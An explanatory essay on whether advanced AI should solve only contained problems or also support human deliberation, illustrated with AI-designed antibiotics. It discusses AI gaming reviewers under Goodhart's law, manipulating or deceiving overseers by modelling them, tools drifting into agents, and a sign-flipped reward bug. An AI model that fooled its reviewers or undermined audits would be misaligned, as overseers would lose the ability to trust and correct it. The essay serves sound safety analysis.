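# Should AI only solve contained problems, or also help people reason about their values?

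## The two kinds of AI and what is in dispute

People who work on AI safety and governance disagree about what the most capable systems should be for. Some want AI that solves well-specified problems, such as designing a drug or proving a theorem, and leaves people to decide what to do with the results. Others want AI that also helps people reason, coordinate and work out what they value. They disagree partly about which kind of system is more dangerous to build and partly about which kind of help people need most.

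### A new antibiotic, and who should get it

In August 2025, a team at MIT led by the bioengineer James Collins announced two compounds it had designed with AI. NG1 kills the bacterium that causes gonorrhea, including drug-resistant strains. DN1 works against MRSA, a form of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists many common antibiotics.

MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* describes the series of filters that led to NG1. The team began with about 45 million chemical fragments and screened them with models that Collins's lab had trained to predict activity against the gonorrhea bacterium. Nearly 4 million passed. The researchers removed fragments that looked toxic to human cells or too similar to existing antibiotics, which left about 1 million, and then narrowed these to one, F1, through more computation and lab work. Two generative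 programs built about 7 million molecules around F1. Another screen cut those to about 1,000, and the team chose 80 to try to have synthesized. Chemical suppliers could make two. One of them, NG1, killed the bacteria in a lab dish and in infected mice. For DN1, the programs had no starting fragment and produced more than 29 million molecules. The team made and tested 22, and six showed strong activity.

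This is a good job for a machine because somebody can check whether the bacteria die. The same goes for ApexGO, a University of Pennsylvania tool that alters peptides (short chains of amino acids) to make them deadlier to bacteria. Its makers started from 10 peptides of extinct organisms and had the tool produce 10 variants of each. NIH's *AI tool could speed antibiotic development* (2026) reports that 86 of the 100 killed at least one kind of bacterium and that 68 percent worked better than the peptide they came from. As of June 2026, according to Nature's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance*, all antibiotics from AI were still at the preclinical stage. Human trials are a harder test than a lab dish, but they also check whether a drug works.

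If one of these compounds passes, doctors and health ministries have to decide who gets it first and how sparingly to use it, because bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic faster the more widely people use it. Since 2017, the World Health Organization (WHO) has sorted antibiotics into three groups, Access, Watch and Reserve. WHO's *The selection and use of essential medicines, 2025* (2025) presents this scheme as a tool for monitoring use and curbing resistance. Reserve drugs are last resorts. According to WHO's *Antibiotics groups*, they should be accessible, but only for highly specific patients whose other options have failed or don't suit them.

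That rule doesn't settle the hard part. Littmann and Viens (2015), in *The Ethical Significance of Antimicrobial Resistance*, discuss a proposal to give antibiotics only where they prevent a substantial risk of irretrievable harm. Some patients would stay ill for longer, or run a higher risk of dying, so that the drug still works for others later. Littmann and Viens also ask whether, if equal access around the world would make a last-resort drug ineffective sooner, that would justify keeping it for those who need it most.

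Concern for future generations does not settle whether to hold antibiotics back. People usually cite it as a reason to do so, but *Whose burden, whose benefit?*, which examines WHO's guidelines on giving the antibiotic azithromycin to whole populations, points out that children whom a drug saves today grow up and have children of their own, so the same concern can support wider use now. In the Swedish focus groups of *An Effort Worth Making*, participants tended to put society's needs first and then worried about the patients who would go untreated. One asked, "Who decides whom should be given antibiotics or not?"

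Better forecasts would help, up to a point. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a perfect model predicts wide use of the new drug would save 50,000 people over ten years, after which the drug would be useless, while sparing use would save 20,000 in those ten years and 60,000 more in the next forty. Sparing use would save 30,000 more lives in total. Someone who thinks a doctor owes more to their current patient than to people not yet born could accept all of these figures and still choose wide use, and no experiment would show that they were wrong.

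The two tasks are not fully separate. Before any program generated a molecule, someone had to choose which bacterium to attack, and Littmann and Viens note that a drug for resistant tuberculosis would mostly help poorer countries, while one for resistant hospital infections would appeal more to countries with advanced health care. Supposedly neutral calculations also involve value judgments. Littmann and Viens describe work by Joanna Coast and Richard D. Smith on economic models of drug resistance, which can lead to very different policy recommendations depending on what the modeler chose to maximize. Still, questions that an experiment could settle differ from those that would remain after every experiment was done.

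*Contained AI* is AI whose developers restrict its actions, subject matter or knowledge so that it solves set problems and does little else. The programs that produced NG1 fit this definition well, since they took in chemical data and produced molecules. *Deliberation support* is AI that helps people reason, coordinate or work out what they value, while the people still decide. For example, a system could help a health ministry decide who should receive NG1 by setting out the options, finding objections or summarizing what thousands of patients had said. If the ministry let the system make the decision, it would no longer be deliberation support.

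### Freedom to act and subject matter

People debating contained AI often conflate two questions: how freely a system may act, and whether people ask it about the world or about values.

AI systems are usually divided by their freedom to act into *tool AI*, which returns answers or designs for a person to use and does not pursue goals by acting on its own, and *agents*, which choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Either kind could discuss questions of value. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of a long online essay in favor of tool AI, proposes restricting what AI does on its own without keeping it away from such questions. The essay uses "Tool AI" more broadly, for AI that stays under human control, and treats autonomy, generality and capability as separate properties. It would forbid systems that have all three to a high degree. The same chapter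 welcomes AI that would mediate disputes between large groups, or let a person "talk to a city" by drawing together the views of millions of residents.

Crossing the two questions gives a grid:

| | People ask it about the world | People ask it about values |
|---|---|---|
| **It answers, and people act** | A protein-structure predictor | A chatbot that discusses a moral dilemma |
| **It acts on its own** | A research agent | An AI that makes policy itself |

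AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the standard protein-structure predictor. It takes a protein's amino acid sequence and returns the shape the protein probably folds into, and a biologist decides how to use the result. AlphaFold is also small. Keep The Future Human estimates that it took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4. Because predicting protein shapes doesn't require a *human model*, AlphaFold has almost none. A human model is whatever an AI system has learned about how people think, what they approve of and how they react.

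A research agent could do work like that on NG1 with fewer people involved. The Antibiotics-AI Project's *Harnessing AI to discover & design novel antibiotics* describes a loop in which researchers test compounds on bacteria, train a model on the results, use the model to find or design new candidates, and test those. An agent could run that loop itself, ordering the chemicals, reading the results and choosing the next experiment. It would still be working on a question about the world, but it would now act on any mistakes in its goal. The *alignment problem* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, rather than something that only resembled it during training.

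*Goodhart's law*, from economics, describes one common way for this to go wrong. It holds that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once something is optimized to score well on it. The antibiotic work had a similar but harmless problem. The programs generated millions of molecules with excellent predicted activity, but most of the finalists proved impossible to make, because a good score for killing bacteria had little to do with whether a chemist could make them. A supplier's refusal revealed this at once. An agent with a budget and free use of a laboratory might find ways to score well that are harder to notice.

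The chatbot in the upper right of the grid can affect the world only through the person reading it. Suppose a hospital pharmacist has the last course of a Reserve drug and asks for help thinking about which of two patients should get it. In a good conversation, they might start from a principle the pharmacist already holds, try it on a few other cases, and find one where it leads to an answer the pharmacist can't accept. The pharmacist then has to revise either the principle or the judgement about that case. Philosophers, following John Rawls, call the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together *reflective equilibrium*. The chatbot needs a good deal of the human model that AlphaFold lacks to be useful here, and there is no agreed test of whether it has made the pharmacist wiser or only persuaded them.

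The last cell is mostly empty so far, though the title of Albania's "virtual minister", an AI system called Diella, seems to belong there. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports on a video message in which Diella presents the government's new system for public purchasing. In the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Prime Minister Edi Rama stresses that technology will support every step of the process and that humans will still make the decisions. By that description, Diella belongs one row higher than its title suggests. An AI that made policy would choose among the competing claims on a scarce drug and put its decision into effect.

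The grid sorts uses of AI, so one system can fall into several cells. The same language model might explain a protein, talk through a dilemma and, if connected to a laboratory, run experiments. Keep The Future Human concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. So "contained" describes the limits developers place and maintain on a system at least as much as the system itself. Contained AI belongs mainly in the upper left, though a research agent might qualify if its developers restricted it tightly enough. Deliberation support belongs mainly in the upper right.

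### Computers as aids to thought

The idea that computers should help with more than set problems is older than most AI research. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computing pioneer Licklider (1960) complained that computers could only solve problems that somebody had already formulated, and wanted them to help formulate problems too. People would still set the goals and judge the results, "at least in the early years". Licklider had logged a season of his own work and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures. The engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) had a broader aim in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He wanted to improve people's ability to approach a complex situation, understand it and find solutions, and he included the problems of diplomats and executives. In his worked example,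 an architect's computer "clerk" calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Neither writer proposed asking the machine which goals were worth having. Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, lasting perhaps ten years or perhaps five hundred, until machines outdid people at most thinking.

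### Four positions

Much of the current dispute is about how far AI should go beyond the clerk's role, and when. The four main answers lead to different ways of handling the new antibiotic.

1. Contained AI only. AI designs the drug, perhaps predicts how fast resistance to it will spread, and stops there. Doctors, patients and legislatures argue about who gets it with the means they already have. Somebody who holds this view has to think that those means are good enough, or at any rate that AI would make them worse.

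2. Contained AI first, deliberation support later. The restrictions are the same for now, but they are meant to end. Limited systems cure diseases and speed up science while researchers learn how to build and check systems that people could trust with harder conversations. This works only if the large decisions about values can wait that long, and if somebody can keep less careful developers from going ahead in the meantime.

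3. Both now. The ministry gets help with the allocation when the drug arrives, since it will have to decide then anyway. *Engineering the future* comes close to this position, for all its insistence on tools. The view depends on AI being able to help people think about values without quietly supplying the values, and on people being able to tell the difference.

4. Handoff of value questions to AI, where *handoff* means the deliberate transfer of important decisions from people to AI. Here the system decides who receives the drug. A modest version transfers particular decisions under values that people have chosen; a thorough one also transfers the choice of values. Either needs an AI that judges such things at least as well as people do, and the thorough version needs some way of knowing this that does not simply take the AI's word for it.

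## What it means to contain an AI

Proposals to keep AI to contained problems have so far restricted one of four things: what comes out of the system, what it may do, which subject it works on, or which powers it may combine. The programs behind NG1 would meet any of these limits. A chatbot with no internet connection would meet a limit on actions, because it can only produce text, but not a limit on subject, because it will discuss enzymes, nuclear strategy or a failing marriage. Some researchers would also limit what a system knows about people. All of these limits depend on somebody setting them up correctly.

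### Answers only

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known classification of AI systems in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* acts on its own, possibly for very distant objectives. Even an AI that worked unsupervised in an office and never took over anything would count as a sovereign. A *tool* is a system not designed to pursue goals. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, places these types on two scales, based on how strongly the system pursues goals and how much control people keep over what it does.

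An AI that can only answer questions, called an oracle, can't order chemicals or move money, so a bad answer does no harm until a person acts on it. Bostrom thought a genie, which carries out commands, looked more dangerous for this reason. Anyone prepared to lock a genie in a strong physical enclosure might as well give it less access to the world from the start and ask it for blueprints.

The remaining danger depends largely on whether people can judge the answers, which is much easier for a molecule like NG1 than for a fifty-year plan for using the molecule. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern lists other worries from Bostrom's book. An oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or make the world simpler and so easier to predict. An oracle that worked perfectly would also give great power to whoever controlled it.

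One safeguard is to have the system describe the consequences of a plan before anyone agrees to it. The notes in *Superintelligence 15* identify a weakness in this. Suppose an AI proposes a scheme for rationing NG1 that turns away every patient over seventy, and sums up the effects in two pages. If it has never learned that people would object to the age cutoff, it has no reason to mention it in the summary. A preview helps most when the system knows enough about people's values to suspect, but not be sure, that they would object.

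Limiting an AI to answering questions mostly slows down its work. A daily check-in might add little delay if the system did an enormous amount of work in between, but requiring a person to understand every internal decision would make it extremely slow. The restriction doesn't limit what the AI is able to do. Bostrom thought each type of AI could more or less do the work of the others. For instance, an oracle could write the program for a sovereign, and somebody could run it.

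### Advice without action

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, favored a kind of AI that would need less confinement. In 2012 he criticized the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI, for neglecting what he called tool AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that would be served by tricking anyone into taking it.

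Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given a fixed body of data. A tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculating from the executing, they can leave the executing out. Karnofsky thought this was possible with nearly all existing software and expected the same of very general AI. The oracles people were discussing at the time seemed different to him, because people mostly imagined an agent shut in a box, with goals that its owners had to hold in check.

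Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), starting with the calculating step. Google Maps doesn't check every possible route, and no planner could check every possible plan for a hard problem. A planner has to search cleverly, and what it finds depends on how it searches. His example was the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to come up with a program that could solve any position in at most 20. An AI that planned better than people do would need to be able to do original computer science and write its own code. Saying that it only makes suggestions would then describe very little of what happened inside it.

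Yudkowsky also worried about the summarizing step. If a user asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it moved a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Somebody has to design a way to turn that tree into an explanation, and Yudkowsky argued that the obvious ways to score explanations fail. One is to score the system on whether the user ends up with accurate beliefs. In a case he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine says that death is certain, and the patient despairs and dies, so the report was accurate. If the system is scored on whether the outcome is good, it might tell the patient something false that leads to a good outcome.

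Karnofsky could reply that his tool doesn't optimize the explanation. That was a fair description of Google Maps, but it doesn't fit modern chatbots well. Developers refine chatbots with rewards based on human feedback, which Keep The Future Human calls the dominant alignment method, so training optimizes the explanation, the step Karnofsky treated as harmless. His separation still works well for a program that outputs a molecule, but Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about an AI that talks people through a decision.

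A tool can also lead to an agent without anyone being deceived. *Tools want to become agents* describes an AI tool that has to find the best plan within its owner's resources. The AI is itself one of those resources and may be better than any of the others, so the best plan may be to let it act. The owner can refuse, but refusing gets harder if competitors have let their AIs act.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has tried to remove goals earlier, in training. In 2025 he and several colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would learn to explain the world instead of acting in it or pleasing people. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, the same year to develop the idea. One proposed use is to guard other AI systems. The Scientist AI would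 estimate how likely an agent's next action was to cause harm, and the agent could proceed only if the estimate was low enough. That might be very useful, but the Scientist AI, though not an agent itself, would then be part of a larger system that acts.

Yudkowsky had raised a difficulty for any such design years earlier, in a passage that *Superintelligence 15* quotes. He argued that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, because it has to choose what to find out and which of countless possible answers to produce. This shows that a powerful question-answerer must search for things, but it leaves open whether the system must also have goals for what happens in the world after it answers. Bengio's proposal depends on the system not needing such goals.

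Forbidding an AI to act stops it from carrying out a mistaken plan before anyone has seen the plan, but doesn't protect people from accepting bad advice. The drawbacks of forbidding action vary enormously from one use to another, and Yudkowsky noted that most software already acts without asking. For example, a car's stability control responds to a skid without waiting for the driver's approval.

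### One subject at a time

A system can also stay narrow. The engineer Eric Drexler developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he pictured advanced AI as a large collection of separate services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* sums up his question as what would happen if future AI looked a lot like current AI, but better. Its example is a superhuman Google Translate that could catch subtleties even a native speaker would miss and still be unable to plan a bank robbery.

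Limiting an AI to a narrow task removes some dangers that the other restrictions leave in place. A protein predictor cannot work out that its users are about to switch it off, or how to respond. A narrow system is also easier to test, because the testers know roughly what kinds of questions it will be given.

Narrow systems can still be dangerous in two ways. First, some subjects are dangerous in themselves. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that an expert virology system, for example, should face extra scrutiny even if it is narrow and only gives answers. Second, narrow systems can fail badly in unfamiliar situations. Gwern points out that data collected from human experts lacks examples of the situations where the worst mistakes would happen, because experts avoid those situations. A program trained on such data may have no goals and still do something stupid the first time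 conditions change.

The drawback is that real tasks require knowledge from more than one subject. Aguirre notes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough to be safe, even though driving looks like one narrow skill. Predicting how fast resistance to NG1 will spread requires some knowledge of microbiology and of why doctors overprescribe.

Drexler proposed combining services to regain the breadth that each one lacks. People could inspect what passes between the services, which is an advantage over one huge network as long as somebody does inspect it. He didn't think this would eliminate agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The same post argues that tools are probably key components of AI that follows instructions, and that anyone who had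 such AI could build dangerous agents by the same methods.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The chapter on tool AI discussed earlier comes from an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. He distinguishes three powers: autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at tasks). He would let developers build systems with any one of these and, with much more care, any two. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while AlphaFold is expert but narrow and passive. Aguirre calls the combination of all three at high levels the "triple intersection", and he uses it to define artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Only humans had this combination when he wrote, and he thinks it would let machines replace people wholesale.

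He proposes tiers of regulation on this basis. A *safety case* here is a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low.

| Tier | The system is strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three powers | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case and independent safety audits |
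| 3 | All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, with an off-switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Anything above the computing caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre argues for closing the gates to AGI, but the ban in the table is conditional. A developer could build a tier 3 system after meeting requirements that he expects almost nobody to meet soon. The outright prohibition applies above 10^27 computing operations for training or 10^20 operations per second in use, and only an international agreement could lift it. The training cap is about fifty times the roughly 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4.

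Aguirre relies on computing power because it is easy to count and the chips are hard to make, but it is a rough stand-in for ability. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, a result that took 10^27 operations today would take about 10^25 in five years, and the cap would no longer constrain it. He admits that such a limit might not be useful for long.

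For systems that do act, Aguirre wants quantitative guarantees. Keep The Future Human defines a guarantee as the probability that something will happen, with a reason to believe the figure, as engineers already give for other dangerous equipment. This is a demanding standard for an agent. In a footnote, Aguirre calculates that a 20-step task succeeds only about half the time if each step is 97 percent reliable (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). By the same arithmetic, an agent that had to complete all 1,000 independent steps of a task correctly 99 percent of the time could fail on only about one step in 100,000.

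A proof would be the strongest reason to believe such a number. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will make it possible to prove more complicated properties of large ones, perhaps including AI systems themselves. AI has become much better at producing computer-checked proofs since he wrote, but someone still has to state precisely what to prove. That is difficult for "a person can shut it down" and much harder for "it will not harm the patient."

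*Keep The Future Human* concedes in a footnote to its tool AI chapter that pushing hard on any one of the three powers tends to raise the others. A system that can answer almost any question about running a laboratory is close to being able to run one. The footnote suggests training models with a crippled ability to plan, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the system less useful for the things people want from a capable assistant. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, goes further and argues that engineers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, because training for effectiveness tends to make AI behave more like an agent.

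Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if somebody could easily make it carry out long tasks without much supervision, even if its developer sells it as a chatbot. He counts it as strongly intelligent if it matches human experts across a broad range of tasks. On those definitions, it is hard to see how the leading general models of late 2026 could stay out of tier 3, so his proposal would now mean withdrawing or restricting products that people use every day.

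Aguirre wants more than contained AI. Besides mediating disputes and letting people talk to a city, he wants AI to help groups understand each other's concerns instead of caricatures of them, and to find ways out of situations where anyone who moved first would be worse off, such as antibiotic resistance. He also wants everyone to have access to an AI assistant with a fiduciary duty, the kind a lawyer owes a client, to put its user's interests above those of the company that provides it. Such an assistant would need to know its user very well. All of these uses are deliberation support, or close to it.

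Knowledge like that also helps anyone who wants to manipulate the user. Keep The Future Human counts personalized persuasion among the significant threats from the AI it would permit, and its answer to whether such tools are manageable at all is "a clear...maybe." Keeping the three powers apart is meant to prevent a loss of control over machines, and it barely addresses a tool that is good at changing minds.

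Aguirre accepts that his limits would delay some cures, but he argues that humanity can wait and still get the benefits of AGI later, while a fatal mistake would be permanent. This argument is strong for humanity as a whole but weaker for somebody who will die of a resistant infection before the wait is over.

### Whether tools lose to agents

Even if tools are safer, people might not stick with them. Gwern argued in 2016 that they wouldn't, partly because of economics and partly because of how intelligence works.

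The economic half starts with Gwern's observation that customers want driving directions only to help them get somewhere. An AI that does the whole job is therefore worth more than one that advises on it. Relying on a person also limits speed. If human review takes up half the time in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process. In general, if people account for a fraction *h* of the time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast.

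The delay from waiting for human approval can be very harmful in finance, but it matters little in a laboratory. If one round of antibiotic testing takes 28 days of chemistry and bacterial growth, plus one day for a chemist to approve the next batch, removing the chemist saves only about 3 percent of the time, which is a poor reason to give up the only human check.

People working with an AI may also stop contributing anything useful. Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. This is easier to show in chess because the rules determine who won. Nobody can score a ministry's rationing policy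 that way, so it is much harder to tell when human involvement has started to make the results worse.

The half about intelligence is more original. Gwern argues that a system learns better when it can choose its actions, even if people only want answers from it. Suppose an AI has to find the lowest dose of NG1 that kills a bacterium, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it learns from randomly chosen doses, it needs on the order of a thousand results. If it can choose each dose, it can test the middle of the range, rule out half, and repeat, which takes about ten tests. The essay applies the same point to choosing which data to study, how long to think, and how to design the next network. The Go program AlphaGo first learned by predicting human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

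Gwern then adds a short proof that agents never do worse than tools. An agent can decline to act and just give answers, so it can match any tool, and it beats the tool whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. It also compares only performance, while Karnofsky claimed that tools would be much safer, not that they would perform better.

The argument uses "agent" both for systems that act in the outside world and for systems that choose their own steps while working out an answer. Much of what Gwern counts as action is of the second kind, like deciding which part of an image to look at twice, and requires no power to act outside the computer. Aguirre reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56 percent on a test of PhD-level science questions, while o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to think at length before answering, scored 78 and 88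 percent. The newer models had more freedom in how they reached an answer, but they still only gave answers. Even the dose-finding AI could send each choice to a chemist, or work from a short list of permitted experiments. Karnofsky suggested much the same for data collection in 2012.

As of 2026, the economic prediction has held up very well for general-purpose systems. In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that autonomy still lagged behind other abilities and that companies were putting vast resources into it. The strongest models now work as agents and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that agents make business sense and that users want them.

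The prediction about intelligence has had more mixed results. Today's agents learned much of what they know by predicting a fixed body of text, which is about as tool-like as training gets, and reinforcement learning was added afterward. Specialized tools are also still in use. The programs that designed NG1 didn't need to act on their own, and a more autonomous version would still have had to wait for the bacteria to grow. Drexler had expected narrow systems to win on economic grounds, and so far each side has been right about a different part of the market.

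### Changing what pays

Gwern allows that regulation or fear of disaster could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them would always be there. That is probably true, but regulation can hold under constant pressure. Drug companies are always under pressure to skip clinical trials, which are slow and expensive, but they run them because they can't sell the drug otherwise.

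Aguirre would start with liability, since legislatures can pass it faster than a system of regulation. Developers of AI in the triple intersection would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even if nobody proved them careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could sue any of the companies responsible for the full damages, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. The ordinary rules would apply if a developer showed that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable. Courts could also order a dangerous project to stop.

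A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why strict liability might work and where it would fail. Suppose an agent would earn a company $1 billion more than a tool but would have a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion. If fault is so hard to prove that the company expects to pay only a tenth of that, its expected bill is $500 million, and it builds the agent. Under strict liability, the expected bill rises to $5 billion, and the company builds the tool. But if the company is worth only $50 billion, that is the most it can lose. Its expected loss is then $500 million again, and it builds the agent.

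Liability therefore works best on accidents that a company could survive. Aguirre accepts that it is the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale public risks and that licensing has to take over. But a developer can move to a country without licensing, and the threat of lawsuits doesn't deter armies. Closing these gaps would take an agreement among governments, at least the United States and China. Karnofsky had answered a similar objection, that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead, by saying that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

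The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, has tried to work out what a world that chose tools would look like. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote its Tool AI scenario after interviewing experts, including Aguirre. They ask how many of the benefits people expect from AGI could come from advanced systems that assist people and have little agency. The institute presents the scenario as plausible under specific conditions, not as a forecast. It also commissioned forecasting questions on the milestones along the way. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), Erkers discusses the trade-off between safety and speed on this path. A developer who takes it alone is the only one to slow down, but everyone shares the safety benefit, including competitors who keep their agents.

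## Whether AI is safer if it knows little about people

An AI that can't act may still be good at persuading people, and so may a narrow AI that works only on advertising. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) thought the knowledge behind that skill was itself dangerous. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), they asked safety researchers to put more effort into advanced AI that works without a model of humans. This is the strongest argument for contained AI, because it applies even to a system that does nothing but advise well-meaning people.

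### A transit plan that looks good

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine engineers who want an advanced AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. The engineers think the AI is probably safe but aren't sure, so they first run it in a sandbox (a sealed test environment) on data from a made-up city, then from stranger ones to see how it handles unfamiliar cases. Each time it returns sensible-looking designs, with figures and arguments to support them. The engineers then have to decide whether to give it the real city's data and build what it proposes.

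The answer depends a lot on whether the AI has learned about people. If it knows about track, trains and travel times but nothing about its reviewers, then a plan looking good to them is decent evidence that it is good. An AI that learned from human approval has two targets, a plan that works and a plan that reviewers like. These are usually the same, but when they differ, the sandbox test favors the plan that reviewers like, because it measures only their opinion. This is another case of Goodhart's law, which Kumar and Garrabrant compare to a student preparing for an exam by studying past papers instead of the material. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of how well they know the subject.

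One argument for limiting what an AI knows about people is that it helps preserve an *independent audit*, meaning a check on the AI's output whose errors the AI has not learned to exploit. The argument uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The more an AI's output reflects how its reviewers think, the less evidence a favorable review provides that the output is good.

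If an AI knows what fools its reviewers, their approval could become much weaker evidence that a design is good. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 designs are good, and that reviewers pass 90 percent of the good designs and 10 percent of the bad ones. Then 90 good and 90 bad designs pass, so a design that passed has a 50 percent chance of being good. If the AI's knowledge raises the pass rate for bad designs to 60 percent, 540 of them pass, and that chance falls to 90/630, or about 14 percent, though the reviewers may feel as confident as before.

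A second reviewer helps much less when each reviewer passes most bad designs. If the reviewers make mistakes independently, a design that both pass has a 0.9 probability of being good when each passes 10 percent of bad designs, but only 0.2 when each passes 60 percent. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, though, since a trick that works on one engineer is likely to work on another.

These figures assume that knowledge of people does nothing to improve the designs, which understates the value of human models. A transit planner does better by knowing that passengers avoid dark underpasses and hate changing trains with a stroller. If that sort of knowledge raised the share of good designs from 10 to 40 percent, a design that passed would again have a 0.5 probability of being good, even if reviewers passed 60 percent of the bad ones. So a human model can make up for the damage it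 does to the audit, but only if it improves the designs a great deal. It would barely improve the design of a gonorrhea drug. It might well improve a plan for rationing the drug, but reviewers of that plan would have little except their own judgement to rely on, so the damage to the audit would also be worse.

Even when an AI knows little about people, engineers who keep rejecting strange designs and adjusting the system may end up with a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure toward hidden flaws is weaker than it would be if the AI had a model of people, because it acts only when engineers adjust the system. An AI with such a model can shape its output to suit the reviewers every time it works on a design.

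### Mistakes in building the system

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a team with a sound theory of safe AI could introduce bugs when implementing it. Suppose the team means to build an AI for one limited task but accidentally builds one that pursues some goal without limit. Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that goal be abstract, like solving puzzles, than tied to human preferences. If a bug reversed the sign of a goal based on what people want, the AI would pursue what they most want to avoid.

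*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports a small accident of this kind at OpenAI. While the company was training an early language model on human ratings, a coding error flipped the sign of the reward. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else, in fluent English. Without information about what offended people, the model could not have failed in this way, though it could have failed in many others.

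A good psychological model also makes it easier for an AI to trick people, because the AI can predict which mistakes an overseer will make or which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so that a small error in building a system to model people could produce one that manipulates them. For example, an AI that predicts which explanation will convince a pharmacist can use that prediction to inform or mislead the pharmacist.

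Another danger is that outsiders could extort an AI that cares about people by threatening to hurt someone. The same threat would not work on an AI that only cares about puzzles.

The authors add two worries that are more speculative. A very detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. And because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though the authors think this second effect is probably small.

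All of this concerns the worst outcomes. A system that knows little about people could easily do more everyday harm, as with the rationing plan whose summary left out the age cutoff. Whether ignorance is safer overall therefore depends on how likely the worst outcomes are. Someone who thinks disaster is a real possibility should accept many clumsy plans to make it less likely, but someone who thinks it is remote would be giving up useful help for little added safety.

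### What an ignorant system is good for

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge difficulties, the biggest of which is making such an AI useful. Most of what people want from AI is hard to specify without referring to people, which is why so much safety research tries to have the machine learn what people want. To use an AI that knows nothing about them, people would have to turn their needs into exact tasks themselves, or get help from another AI that was equally ignorant of people. Even access to an AI that was superhuman at proving theorems or building things atom by atom would not be enough to make the future good.

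Tasks also reveal information about whoever set them. The transit system is for human passengers, so it is hard to describe the task without describing them a little. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that abstract puzzles also contain traces of their designers. The MIT antibiotic work contains such traces in its filter for toxicity to human cells and its list of existing antibiotics, which records what earlier chemists thought worth trying.

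How much an AI learns about people depends on its task. Knowing which chemicals poison human cells is very little help in deceiving a person. The knowledge that matters for an audit is how reviewers judge, and a program that designs molecules could learn a lot of human biology without learning that. A transit-planning program would soon learn some of it, because its work depends on what passengers will tolerate, and the reviewers are passengers too.

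### Garrabrant and Shah

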